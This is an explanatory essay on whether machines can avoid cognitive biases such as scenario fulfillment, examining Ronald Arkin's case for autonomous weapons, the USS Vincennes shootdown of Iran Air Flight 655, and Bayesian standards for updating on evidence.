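# Can an AI or robot be invulnerable to cognitive biases such as scenario fulfillment?

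## What does it mean to say a machine need not be vulnerable to a cognitive bias?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment from a stated standard of good reasoning. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the notion in 1972, and psychologists have since described many such biases in people. One is scenario fulfillment, in which a person, typically under stress, distorts or neglects incoming information so that it fits a situation they have already assumed. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote of scenario fulfillment in his 2010 article *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots "need not be vulnerable to such patterns of behavior".

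The sentence comes from Arkin's argument that autonomous weapons could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Once given a mission, these robots choose and attack targets without further human intervention. Arkin gives six reasons. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It may carry better sensors than human eyes and ears. Its designers can leave out the emotions that cloud judgment. It can avoid scenario fulfillment, which Arkin thinks played a part when the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It can combine more information, faster, before it fires. And a robot that works beside soldiers can watch for violations and report them.

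The claim is older than the 2010 article. Arkin made it in a technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*. MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* noted the report's release in October 2007. Lemonodor's *Ethics in Lethal Robots*, a blog post from February 2008, quotes the six reasons from the report, and the fourth already ends with the sentence about robots. Arkin turned the report into a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). While the book was forthcoming, he drew on it for a magazine piece, *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, where he again wrote that robots "need not be vulnerable".

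The wording changes a little in later versions. In the early ones, scenario fulfillment is believed to have contributed "partly" to the shootdown. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, an essay from about 2013, Arkin drops the "partly" and writes that such failings "are believed to have led to" it. He cites the same source, a 1991 chapter by the political scientist Scott Sagan, so the stronger causal claim does not seem to rest on new evidence. In a volume from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA (2017), the claim about robots becomes one about engineering, that they "can be developed so that they are not vulnerable".

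Arkin argues that unmanned systems could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers, but he wrote in 2010 that it was "not my belief" that they could be perfectly ethical. Schieman, writing in the journal *Existenz*, also reads the 2009 book as aiming for improvement on what soldiers do now. Arkin expects this improvement to come well in the future. His evidence is mostly about anger and attitudes. He cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. The survey is relevant to his argument about emotions. For his argument about scenario fulfillment, he cites Sagan's chapter, which concerns a human failure, and no test of a robot.

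### Scenario fulfillment among the other biases

Confirmation bias is the bias most like scenario fulfillment, and it has been studied far more. It means seeking, interpreting or recalling evidence in ways that unduly favour what one already believes. Any of the three can go wrong without the others.

An experiment on how people search for evidence used a fictional custody case. Parent A was average in every respect, while Parent B had striking merits and striking faults. Most participants who were asked which parent should have custody chose B, and so did most of the other participants, who were asked which parent should be denied custody. People apparently looked for reasons to answer "yes" to the question they were given, so the first group focused on merits and the second on faults.

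The classic study of biased interpretation was conducted at Stanford University in 1979. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other finding that they do not. Participants judged the study that agreed with them to be better, and nearly all of them finished with views close to those they started with. Memory can be biased in the same way. In another experiment, people read a profile of a woman who sometimes behaved like an introvert and sometimes like an extrovert. Those who then assessed her for a job as a librarian recalled more of the introverted behaviour, while those who assessed her for a job selling property recalled more of the extroverted behaviour.

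Scenario fulfillment resembles the Stanford result, but the person is also under stress, and the belief is about what is happening right now, such as an attack. The person makes each new report fit that belief. Arkin calls scenario fulfillment "premature cognitive closure", which means settling on an answer before the evidence warrants it.

"Bias" has other meanings that are easy to confuse with these, especially when discussing machines. Statistical bias is the average error of an estimate, and it doesn't require beliefs. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high on average has it. Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that let a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. Suppose a program has seen the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) and has to predict the value at 4. If it prefers straight lines, it will predict 8. But the curve $2x + (x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$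 passes through the same three points and gives 14, so a learner needs some preference beyond the data to make a prediction. Bias can also mean unfair treatment of social groups, as when a lending model turns down applicants from one ethnic group more often than equally creditworthy applicants from another. A system could be free of that unfairness and still misread every report that contradicted its first guess.

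Some definitions of cognitive bias would make Arkin's claim true automatically. A 2021 technical report on AI from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC describes human cognitive bias as bias that occurs when humans process and interpret information. By that definition, no machine has ever had one. But the interesting question is whether a machine can treat evidence in the same faulty way, and answering it requires a standard that applies to both people and machines.

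### Bayes' rule as the standard

The usual standard for changing one's mind is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability. It is easiest to use in its odds form. For a hypothesis $H$, its rival $R$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid R)}$$

or, in words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The prior odds are how probable $H$ is compared with $R$ before one takes the evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if $H$ is true than if $R$ is. A ratio above 1 favours $H$, a ratio below 1 favours $R$, and a ratio of exactly 1 means that the evidence is no help in choosing between them. The posterior odds are the result, and they serve as the prior odds for the next piece of evidence.

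Suppose a robot guards a checkpoint (the numbers here are invented). A car approaches, and the odds are 1 to 4 that it is hostile, or 20%. The car speeds up. If hostile cars do this three times as often as harmless ones, the odds rise to 3 to 4, or about 43%. Then the car stops and the driver waves a white cloth. If hostile drivers do this only one-sixth as often as harmless ones, the odds fall to 3 to 24, which is 1 to 8, or about 11%.

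A person subject to scenario fulfillment would err at the last step, in one of the two ways Arkin calls "distortion or neglect." Neglecting the white cloth means giving it a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the probability of an attack at 43%. Distorting it means reading the cloth as a ruse and giving it a ratio of, say, 2. The odds then become 3 to 2, and the probability rises to 60% when it should have fallen to 11%.

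Attackers do sometimes use ruses, but the one-sixth already accounts for how often they do. Suspicion of this particular car belongs in the prior odds, and letting it also change the meaning of the cloth counts it twice. A strong prior is not in itself a bias, and there are harder cases where the reliability of the evidence is in doubt. In the simple case, though, we can locate the mistake exactly, in the likelihood ratio. Nothing in the formula refers to fear, stress or a human brain, so a program with a bad table of ratios would produce the same 60%.

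### The argument, and the premise it leaves out

Arkin does not spell out why a robot would escape scenario fulfillment. His wording suggests a reason, however. He calls it a "human psychological problem", he places it in stressful situations, and he lists it straight after the point about emotions. The argument is presumably something like this:

1. Scenario fulfillment has human causes: stress, emotion and the need for closure (the wish to have a settled answer).
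2. Engineers can build a machine that lacks those causes.
3. So engineers can build a machine that avoids scenario fulfillment.

The conclusion does not follow unless stress, emotion and the need for closure are the only things that can produce the pattern, in a machine as well as in a person. If the pattern has other causes, removing these will not eliminate it, just as an influenza vaccine does not prevent fevers caused by malaria.

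There is reason to doubt the missing premise even for people. In one experiment, participants read a story about a theft and rated how important various statements were as evidence. Once they believed a particular character was guilty, they rated statements that supported his guilt above those that conflicted with it, although they were in no danger and had no stake in the verdict. Psychologists' proposed explanations of confirmation bias include wishful thinking, but also people's limited capacity to process information and a practical weighing of the consequences of being wrong. The last two are not unique to creatures with emotions. An onboard computer also has finite memory, and someone has to decide how its program weighs a missed attack against a mistaken one.

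The premise about what engineers can leave out is stronger. It only requires that some design omit the harmful emotions, which seems easy to grant. Arkin's own design does include some emotion. The abstract of the 2007 report, which Lemonodor reproduces, recommends "affective functions" that would adapt the robot's behaviour after an unethical act. Time pressure is harder to leave out, because Arkin expects war to become too fast for people to direct, and a robot in such a war would have deadlines even if it felt nothing about them.

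The argument that a machine avoids a failing because it lacks the human cause does hold for some failings. Arkin lists twelve kinds of thinking that lead people to kill civilians in war, among them revenge, profit and genocidal thinking, and calls them alien to current work in artificial intelligence. This is persuasive for revenge, which by definition requires a motive. A machine without that motive cannot take revenge, though it may do something just as terrible. But his list also includes killing "through human error or accident", and accidents need no motive. Scenario fulfillment seems to belong with the accidents, because it is a failure in how evidence is handled. Even if stress were made part of the definition, so that an unstressed machine was exempt, a machine that misread an airliner as an attacker would be just as dangerous.

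The rest of Arkin's design may not make up for this. Its best-known part is the ethical governor, which reviews each action before the robot carries it out, as Park explains in *Ronald C. Arkin*, a synopsis of the 2009 book for the website Just Security. The governor blocks whatever the laws of war prohibit, and it permits an attack only if an obligation from a human commander calls for one. But the governor relies on a description of the situation. If that description wrongly includes a hostile aircraft, the governor will check whether the rules allow an attack on a hostile aircraft, and it may correctly find that they do. Arkin himself counts algorithms that can tell combatants from noncombatants among the problems that remain.

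His point that a robot can risk holding its fire helps somewhat more. A robot that fires only when it is nearly certain will make fewer mistakes of every kind. But scenario fulfillment makes the robot more certain than it should be. At the checkpoint, a rule against firing below 50% would protect the driver if the machine neglected the white cloth (43%), but not if it distorted the cloth (60%). A stricter threshold leaves more room for error, but the bias still inflates the estimate that is compared with it.

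### Three readings of "need not be vulnerable"

Saying that a machine need not be vulnerable to a cognitive bias means that at least one possible design would avoid the bias, whether or not any existing robot does. A machine is vulnerable if the bias could affect it, even if only in situations it never meets. The claim could therefore be weak or extremely strong, depending on what one takes "not vulnerable" to require.

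The weakest version of the claim is that a machine can lack what causes the bias in humans. We can check this from the design, without a trial. If no part of the program represents fear, and nothing in it corresponds to stress or to a wish for an answer, the claim is true of that machine. Arkin's wording best supports this reading, but this reading is also the least informative, because it leaves open what the machine does with a white cloth.

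A more demanding reading is that, in practice, the machine rarely or never shows the pattern under stated and tested conditions. This report calls such a machine "resistant". The evidence would have to come from behaviour. Testers could give the machine early reports that favour one hypothesis and later reports that favour its rival, compare its probabilities with those given by Bayes' rule, and then repeat the trials with less time and noisier sensors. They would also have to test human crews in the same way, because Arkin's standard is comparative. His overall case needs this reading, since it requires robots to misread contrary evidence less often than people do. It would not matter if robots sometimes misread such evidence, or if the causes had nothing to do with human psychology.

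The strongest claim is that the machine cannot show the pattern under any conditions, which is what "invulnerable" ought to mean. One clear failure would refute this claim, but testing cannot prove it, however many trials the machine passes. If a robot passes 300 independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate in trials of that kind is below about 1%. That does not rule out failure, and it tells us little about situations unlike the trials. Only a proof covering every input the machine might receive could establish invulnerability. In his chapter for UNODA, Arkin calls formal verification (the use of mathematical methods to show that a program meets its specification) crucial for ethical robots, and he describes British work that applies it to unmanned aircraft. As he describes it, that work aims to ensure that the system selects the most ethical plan available.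 Such a guarantee would be useful, but it would not show that the system had interpreted its evidence correctly before choosing a plan.

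## What happened aboard the USS Vincennes, and was it scenario fulfillment?

Arkin's only example of scenario fulfillment is the downing of Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the plane, an Airbus A300, was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas, in Iran, to Dubai. The crew of the Vincennes, a cruiser in the Persian Gulf, mistook it for an attacking F-14 fighter and shot it down with two missiles. All 290 people aboard the airliner died.

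The main account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), better known as the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added reviews that disagree on some points that matter here.

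Fogarty's team had the crew's testimony and the tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system, which tracks aircraft and ships by radar and displays the results. The tapes recorded the airliner's position, speed and altitude second by second, but *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) notes that they did not record what the crew said to one another over the ship's internal circuits. The investigators could therefore work out quite precisely what most of the consoles could have shown, but they had to rely on the crew's memory for what was said.

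### Seven minutes and eight seconds

The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats, having opened fire at 10:13 local time, and the crew had other reasons to expect trouble. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, where military and civilian aircraft shared an airfield. Over the previous month, American forces in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges, 125 to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

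Flight 655 took off at 10:17, 27 minutes late. The ship's radar picked it up 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy" under a standing instruction. The identification supervisor looked at the airline timetable at his console, which listed the flight's departure as 9:50. At about 10:20 he saw a military code on his equipment and announced a possible F-14 over the internal circuit. Another crew member then tagged the aircraft as an F-14 on the large screen display.

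A minute later the captain's air warfare adviser told the American commander in the Gulf that an F-14 was approaching, and that the ship would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed, but said to warn the aircraft first. Someone in the combat centre noticed the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge this. Meanwhile one of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the desks.

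The crew sent repeated radio warnings and got no reply. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency because he was busy with the climb and air traffic control. Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away. Sometime after it came within 15, he began to hear that it was descending. He decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of a possible threat. The first missile left the ship when the airliner was 10 nautical miles away and hit it at 8. Impact came 7 minutes and 8 seconds after detection.

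The airliner had climbed the whole way. The tapes and the crew's accounts compare as follows:

| | Aegis tapes | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, which the ship associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude at 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet (one operator); 7,700 and 7,800 feet (two others) |
| Altitude at launch | 12,950 feet and climbing | 10,000 feet and falling (one operator); 7,800 feet (another) |
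| Speed on the final approach | 371 to 385 knots | 445 and 450 knots (two operators) |

### A military code from the wrong aircraft

The false code has the best explanation of any error that day. Warships identify aircraft partly by sending out a radio signal, to which equipment on the aircraft automatically replies with a code. Mode II replies come from military aircraft. Civilian aircraft reply in Mode III, though military ones can too. Flight 655 gave the same Mode III reply from take-off until the missiles hit it. Fogarty's explanation of the Mode II reply has four steps:

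1. As the airliner left Bandar Abbas, the identification supervisor selected it on his display. This also set a range gate, which is a window of distance from which his equipment would accept replies.
2. He kept the airliner selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the plane, but the gate stayed near the airfield, because an operator had to move it by hand.
3. A military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas replied in Mode II. Such a signal would not normally reach a ship so far away, but that day a layer of air over the sea was carrying radio waves well beyond their usual range.
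4. The code appeared on the supervisor's equipment while the airliner was selected on his screen, and he took it to be the airliner's.

The tapes support the first two steps. The third is an inference. Crist found the explanation plausible but wrote that nobody could verify the source of the signal.

It is hard to call this scenario fulfillment. The supervisor may have accepted the code more readily because he was expecting F-14s, but the mistake was matching a real signal to the wrong aircraft. A program reading the same equipment would have received the same code. The main Aegis computer avoided the error because it stored only codes that it could match to a track.

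What happened next looks more like a bias. After hearing about the military code, the tactical information coordinator, an operator who kept the officers informed of what the aircraft was doing, challenged it again and got only a Mode III reply. This should have cast some doubt on the earlier report, though it did not prove the aircraft was civilian. But according to Crist, the coordinator was convinced from then on that he was tracking an F-14.

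### Who was supposed to have fulfilled a scenario

Fogarty applied the term to this coordinator. Because the tapes and the crew's memories disagreed, Fogarty had asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the formal hearing had closed. Drawing on their advice, he wrote that the coordinator seemed to have unconsciously distorted the information he passed on to make the evidence "fit a preconceived scenario", and added "scenario fulfillment" in brackets. Fogarty included this among his opinions, which he kept separate from his findings of fact.

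The phrase "scenario fulfillment" seems to have come from the medical officers, who used it with some hesitation, writing that the concept "could seem as applying in this case" (quoted in Crist). They reasoned that someone certain they face an F-14 may reject information that doesn't fit.

The case against the coordinator is that his console would have shown the aircraft climbing while he reported it descending. He was also under obvious strain, worried that the gunboats would make the officers forget about the aircraft. He used every gap on the circuit to update them, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. If he looked at a rising altitude and reported a falling one because he was sure of an attack, that was scenario fulfillment.

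But Fogarty also gave two more ordinary explanations. The coordinator may have swapped altitude and range when he read his display, or he may have called out only the range, which his listeners took for altitude. The second fits the reported rate of descent, which Crist gives as 1,000 feet per mile. A listener who heard "eleven, ten, nine" and took nautical miles for thousands of feet would have thought the plane was descending at exactly that rate. The coordinator later recalled an altitude of 10,000 feet at a range of 10 nautical miles. Expecting an attack might make such a slip harder to notice, but people mix up numbers on a noisy circuit even when they have no scenario in mind. There is no recording of what he said, so we can't tell which of these happened.

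The air warfare adviser trusted the operators' mistaken report of a descent, which is a different error from misreading the evidence himself. He passed the report on to Rogers as fact, although his own console would have shown him that the aircraft was climbing. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the operators. Crist suggests that the adviser's own picture of the threat also made him less inclined to check. Crist thought this last report to Rogers might have been pivotal and issued the adviser a letter of censure. Crowe thought the altitude was unlikely to have determined the decision to fire, and the Secretary of Defense had the letter withdrawn.

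Scenario fulfillment is harder to diagnose in Rogers. He had been told that the aircraft was transmitting a military code and descending. If both reports had been true, they would have been good evidence of an attack, so becoming more confident when he heard them was consistent with Bayes' rule. He also responded to at least one piece of contrary evidence. According to Crist, he held his fire at 20 nautical miles because the ship had detected no fighter radar.

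The treatment of the other evidence is more questionable, especially in Crowe's defence of the decision. Crowe argued that the airliner's position inside a commercial air corridor meant little, since an attacker might prefer to fly in one, and that an attacker could also send a civilian code. Iranian military aircraft had sometimes done both. But the likelihood ratio would be 1 only if attackers did these things as often as airliners, which do them nearly all the time. Crowe's argument about how to act under uncertainty was better. A captain who thinks an attack fairly unlikely may still fire if he could lose his ship by waiting. That is a judgment about consequences, and it can be right or wrong even when the captain's belief is unbiased.

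The crew of the USS Sides, an American frigate about 18 nautical miles away, had much of the same information. Two of them recalled identifying the aircraft as a regular Iranian passenger flight and telling an officer, who does not remember this. Their captain judged that the aircraft was no threat, based on how far from his ship it would pass, the F-14's ability to attack ships, the absence of radar signals and what Iranian aircraft had done before. So it was possible to look at this information and not see an attack. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the aircraft was heading towards the Vincennes and the Sides was not fighting gunboats. The captain's reasons also suggest he thought the aircraft might be an F-14, but not a dangerous one.

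### Could five people have made the same mistake?

Rogers has rejected the diagnosis of scenario fulfillment in his crew. He writes in *Storm Center*, a 1992 book that Roberts quotes at length, that he asked the medical team how five people at five consoles could have seen something the data did not support. By his account, the team accepted that a person who expects an attack may misread a display, but called it "highly implausible" that five or more people, most of them experienced with the equipment, would all misread it in the same way.

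This is hard to reconcile with what Crist quotes, but there may have been two medical assessments. Fogarty had already used the medical officers' advice when he signed his report on 28 July, whereas the team Roberts describes left on 7 August, after three days with the captain and crew. Roberts treats them as the same team, but Rogers could be quoting a later document about a different question. Its main conclusion, that the crew was psychologically fit for operations, would not settle whether one operator misread a number for thirty seconds.

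The objection also assumes that the five people made their mistakes independently. Suppose each had a 10% chance of misreading the altitude (an invented figure). The chance that all five would do so independently is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. But if one person reads it and the other four believe him, the chance that all five get it wrong is about 10%. Crowe noted that three other members of the watch supported the coordinator, but it was unclear whether they had reached their conclusion independently. They were listening to many of the same reports.

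Some of the agreement may have come even later. Fogarty found that the air control supervisor's figure of 7,800 feet was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling into the sea. That evening the Vincennes sent a message giving the aircraft's altitude as 7,800 feet and its speed as 445 knots. The investigators began their interviews three days later. By then several witnesses could have been remembering the same number from the fall or the message, regardless of what they had seen before the launch.

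On 6 October 1988, five psychologists testified to the House Armed Services Committee for the American Psychological Association and took the opposite view to Rogers. The association had helped arrange the hearing, according to COSSA's *Volume 7 Issue 19* (1988), a newsletter on social science and government. The psychologists concluded that "predictable failings" of human judgment under intense stress, made worse by complex technology, had clearly contributed to the shootdown. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that they blamed a combination of too much technical information, faulty communication among the crew and outside stress.

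This testimony adds expertise but little new evidence. As Roberts points out, the five had based their conclusions on Fogarty's report and the reviews attached to it. Fogarty had written that stress and distortion "may have played a major role", but the five dropped the "may" when they testified. Congress then funded a research programme on tactical decisions under stress, and its researchers cited the Vincennes as an example of the problem. The testimony and the later citations therefore repeat Fogarty's guess without independently confirming it.

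### The second aircraft

Another explanation is that the crew saw a real descent, but by a different plane. Dotterway (1992) developed this explanation in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School that drew on interviews with Rogers.

Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474. The Sides, which shared data with the Vincennes over a radio link, reported the same aircraft as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks to one aircraft and kept the number 4131, without alerting the operators to the change. Another American ship then gave the freed number, 4474, to a Navy A-6 attack plane that was descending more than 100 nautical miles away, and a British ship brought this track into the link. Rogers says that when the airliner was about 20 nautical miles from the Vincennes, he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" Someone typed in the number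 and read him the figures for the A-6: 12,000 feet, descending, 459 knots.

The tapes give this some support. At 10:22 an operator on the Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds. That track belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The airliner never exceeded 385 knots, yet two crew members remembered its speed as 445 and 450. These remembered speeds are the best evidence that the crew attributed figures from the A-6 to the airliner, though the evening message could have spread the number among the witnesses.

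Dotterway's statistical argument is weaker. She plotted 18 altitudes that the crew recalled against time and found a modest downward trend, with a correlation of −0.49. The correlation strengthened to −0.84 after she removed the recollections that were close to the airliner's real climb and two others that seemed out of place. But removing the recollections that match the climb is bound to make the rest look less like one. Eight of the remaining nine lie between 5,500 and 7,800 feet, and the trend depends heavily on the ninth, an altitude of 12,000 feet recalled for 10:22. That one does resemble the A-6, but without it the correlation weakens to about −0.46. The timing is also a problem, because Aegis dropped track 4474 forty seconds after the operator had selected it. Six of the nine recollections come from the minute of the launch, when the A-6 should no longer have been available under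 that number.

Fogarty's report found that no track crossover occurred on the data link, but this doesn't necessarily rule out the hypothesis. He had checked whether two aircraft shared the number 4131, while Dotterway's claim is about the reuse of 4474. Rogers says that he briefed the investigators on the track numbers, but Roberts found no sign that they used this information in the report. She also cites journalists who reported that the investigators had not interviewed commanders on the USS Forrestal, the A-6's carrier.

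Roberts thinks we may never know whether stress or the track numbers better explain the reported descent. She was Dotterway's principal adviser, so she is not a neutral judge of the thesis, but her caution seems right. Both could also have contributed, since one glimpse of the A-6's figures could have started a belief in a descent that the coordinator then maintained. If the track numbers explain all of it, the crew read their displays correctly but were looking at data for the wrong aircraft. There would then be no scenario fulfillment to explain, and part of the blame would fall on a machine that had changed a track number without alerting anyone.

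### Would relying on the machine have saved the airliner?

Fogarty wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had taken his information only from the Aegis computer. The computer had the right code and altitude, but the people around it passed on the wrong ones. Fogarty's judgment is probably the best support in the case for Arkin's hope.

Crowe disagreed about how much difference that would have made. Without the F-14 report, the aircraft would have remained an unidentified contact that the crew assumed was hostile, and he thought they would probably have treated it the same way. Fogarty's own list of sixteen grounds for the decision makes this a serious possibility. It includes the military code and the descent, but also the aircraft's course towards the ship, its silence, warnings about the holiday weekend and the memory of the USS Stark, an American frigate that an Iraqi aircraft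 had attacked by mistake the year before. Most of these would have stood even if every report to Rogers had been accurate.

Aegis also had an easier job than the crew. It measured the aircraft's position and motion but did not identify its type, and its radar operators could not tell how large a contact was. Crowe stressed that identifying the type remained a matter for human judgment. Because Aegis never had to decide whether the aircraft was an airliner or a fighter, it could not persist in a wrong answer. Its accurate record of the climb is therefore no evidence of how a machine would behave if it had to make that decision.

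And the equipment helped to cause the error. The range gate did not follow the aircraft that the operator had selected. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude as it changed, so it mostly reached him by word of mouth. Fogarty recommended changing both, and Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. (How people come to rely too much on such displays, which psychologists call automation bias, is a separate problem.)

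An autonomous weapon in the same position would need a program, which Aegis lacked, to classify the aircraft from codes, altitudes, flight paths and unanswered warnings. Its designers could leave out the fear and the shouting, but they would still have to choose how much weight to give the initial label "unknown-assumed enemy" and how much a steady climb should count against it.

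## When is it a mistake to interpret new evidence in the light of prior beliefs?

Any program that identifies aircraft has to start from some estimate of what is likely. Most flights from a civilian airport are airliners, and a program that ignored this would misjudge many of them. So the error in scenario fulfillment must lie in how someone combines prior beliefs with new evidence, not in relying on prior beliefs at all.

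### A radar contact

Suppose a ship's crew detects an aircraft, and the odds that it is hostile rather than civil are 1 to 9, or 10%. (All the numbers are invented.) The crew then receives a military code that a hostile aircraft would be 20 times as likely to send as a civil one. The odds rise to 20 to 9, so the aircraft is 69% likely to be hostile. Using the prior prevents the mistake of going by the code alone, which would give odds of 20 to 1, or 95%.

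Next, the aircraft climbs. Suppose that five in seven airliners in this position climb, but only one in seven attackers does, and the rest descend. A climb is then five times as likely from an airliner as from an attacker, so it lowers the odds of an attacker to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. A descent would have been three times as likely from an attacker. The order of the evidence makes no difference. If the crew had seen the climb first, the odds would have fallen to 1 to 45, and the code would then have raised them to the same 4 to 9.

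An observer who mishandles this evidence gets quite different answers:

| What the observer does | Odds, hostile to civil | Probability hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs the code and the climb correctly | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Ignores the climb | 20 to 9 | 69% |
| Misreads the climb as a descent | 60 to 9 | 87% |
| Counts one code report three times, before the climb | 8,000 to 9 | 99.9% |
| Counts one code report three times, then weighs the climb correctly | 1,600 to 9 | 99.4% |

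Ignoring the climb and misreading it are the neglect and distortion that Arkin had in mind. Counting the code three times is a different kind of mistake, because this observer treats the climb exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Bayes' rule lets us multiply the ratios of several reports only if each report adds something the others did not. If three crew members repeat one code report, the second and third repetitions are just as likely whether the aircraft is hostile or not, so their ratio is 1. An observer who treats them as new evidence becomes so confident that it would take five independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the climb, to bring the probability that the aircraft is hostile below 50%. To others, this would look like a stubborn refusal to accept the climb, although the observer's mistake was in counting the code reports.

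Two observers can disagree without either having made one of these mistakes. A captain with good intelligence of an attack might start from even odds, and the code and the climb would then raise his estimate to 80%. He would have interpreted the evidence in the same way as the first crew. If his intelligence didn't justify even odds, the mistake would be in his prior.

In the example so far, everyone could be sure that the aircraft was climbing. Now suppose the crew only hears someone say "climbing" over a noisy circuit, and such reports are wrong one time in ten. A crew that thinks the aircraft is 69% likely to be hostile should be about 81% confident that it is climbing, while a crew that thinks it is 10% likely to be hostile should be about 95% confident. The more suspicious crew is right to trust the same report less, because it has more reason to expect a descent.

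But the report should shift both crews' odds that the aircraft is hostile by the same factor. Allowing for errors on the circuit, a crew is about 3.1 times as likely to hear "climbing" if the aircraft is an airliner as it is if the aircraft is an attacker, so the suspicious crew should lower its probability that the aircraft is hostile from 69% to 41%. The 3.1 already accounts for the chance that the report is an error. If the crew stays at 69% because it reasons that the aircraft is probably hostile and the report is therefore probably an error, it counts its suspicion twice.

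### Predictable changes of mind

Biased updating also leaves a pattern that we can look for without knowing the right likelihood ratios. Before someone sees a piece of evidence, the average of the probabilities they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal the probability they hold now. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$ that may or may not turn up,

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E)$$

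Probability theorists call this the martingale property. Another name for it is conservation of expected evidence.

Just before the crew learns whether the aircraft is climbing, it puts the probability of an attack at 69%. By its own estimates, there is a 32% chance of a climb, which would lower that probability to 31%, and a 68% chance of a descent, which would raise it to 87%. The weighted average of the two results is still 69%. The crew will probably see a descent and become somewhat more confident, but a climb would reduce its confidence by more than a descent would increase it.

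An observer who gives descents their full weight but ignores climbs would break this rule. His confidence in an attack would rise to 87% after a descent and stay at 69% after a climb, averaging 81%. So he could predict, before looking at the altitude, that looking would on average make him more confident. But if he has good reason to expect that better information will make him more confident, he should be more confident already.

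An observer who also misread every climb as a descent would reach 87% whatever the aircraft did. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, call this pattern "inevitable belief reinforcement". Their example is a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin is red, black or green. This is clearly irrational, because no assignment of priors and likelihoods can justify it.

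The rule concerns what a person can predict from their own information. Someone who knew that the aircraft was an airliner could predict that the crew's estimate would fall, on average from 69% to 47%, but this would not mean the crew had reasoned badly. A violation is also hard to detect in a single case, since one rise in confidence may be a correct response to good evidence. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) therefore looked for a pattern of violations across many questions when testing language models.

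Obeying the rule isn't enough, either. An observer who ignored both climbs and descents would never change his mind predictably, because he would stay at 69% every time, but he would be useless as a lookout.

### Choosing what to look for

People also choose which evidence to collect, and a poor choice can leave them with a false belief even if every report they receive is accurate. The best-known demonstration is the 2-4-6 task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, and they try to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. The experimenter tells them whether each set fits. The rule is any three numbers in increasing order, but many people guess that the numbers go up by two, so they try sets such as 8, 10, 12. Every set they try fits, so they announce their guess and learn that it is wrong.

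Later rule-discovery studies mostly agree with Wason's analysis, according to *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*. Most people try to confirm a favourite hypothesis and do not consider the alternatives.

When participants test 8, 10, 12, the set fits both "up by two" and "increasing", so a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1 between those rules and gives no reason to prefer the narrower one. It does rule out some other rules, such as "numbers below seven". Testing 1, 2, 3 would have distinguished "up by two" from "increasing". Someone who chose poor tests but weighed the answers properly would finish the task unsure, so anyone who finished confident and wrong must also have treated the answers as better evidence than they were.

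Psychologists have disagreed about how bad this way of searching is. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, proposed that much of what their colleagues called confirmation bias was really a "positive test strategy", in which people test cases where they expect the answer to be yes. They aren't avoiding evidence against their hypothesis, because the answer may turn out to be no. A participant who tries 8, 10, 12 risks refuting the "up by two" hypothesis, even though under Wason's rule the answer to such a test is always yes.

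A positive test is often the best way to discover that one is wrong. Gershman (2018) explains in *How to never be wrong* that the argument depends on the target being rare. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 flights into a country carry smuggled goods, and an inspector suspects the 20 flights from one small airfield. Only ten of those carry smuggled goods, and the other ten smuggling flights come from elsewhere. If she searches a suspected flight, there is a 50% chance that it will be clean, which would show that her theory is wrong. If she searches one of the other 980, the chance of finding a counterexample is about 1%, so she should start with the flights she suspects.

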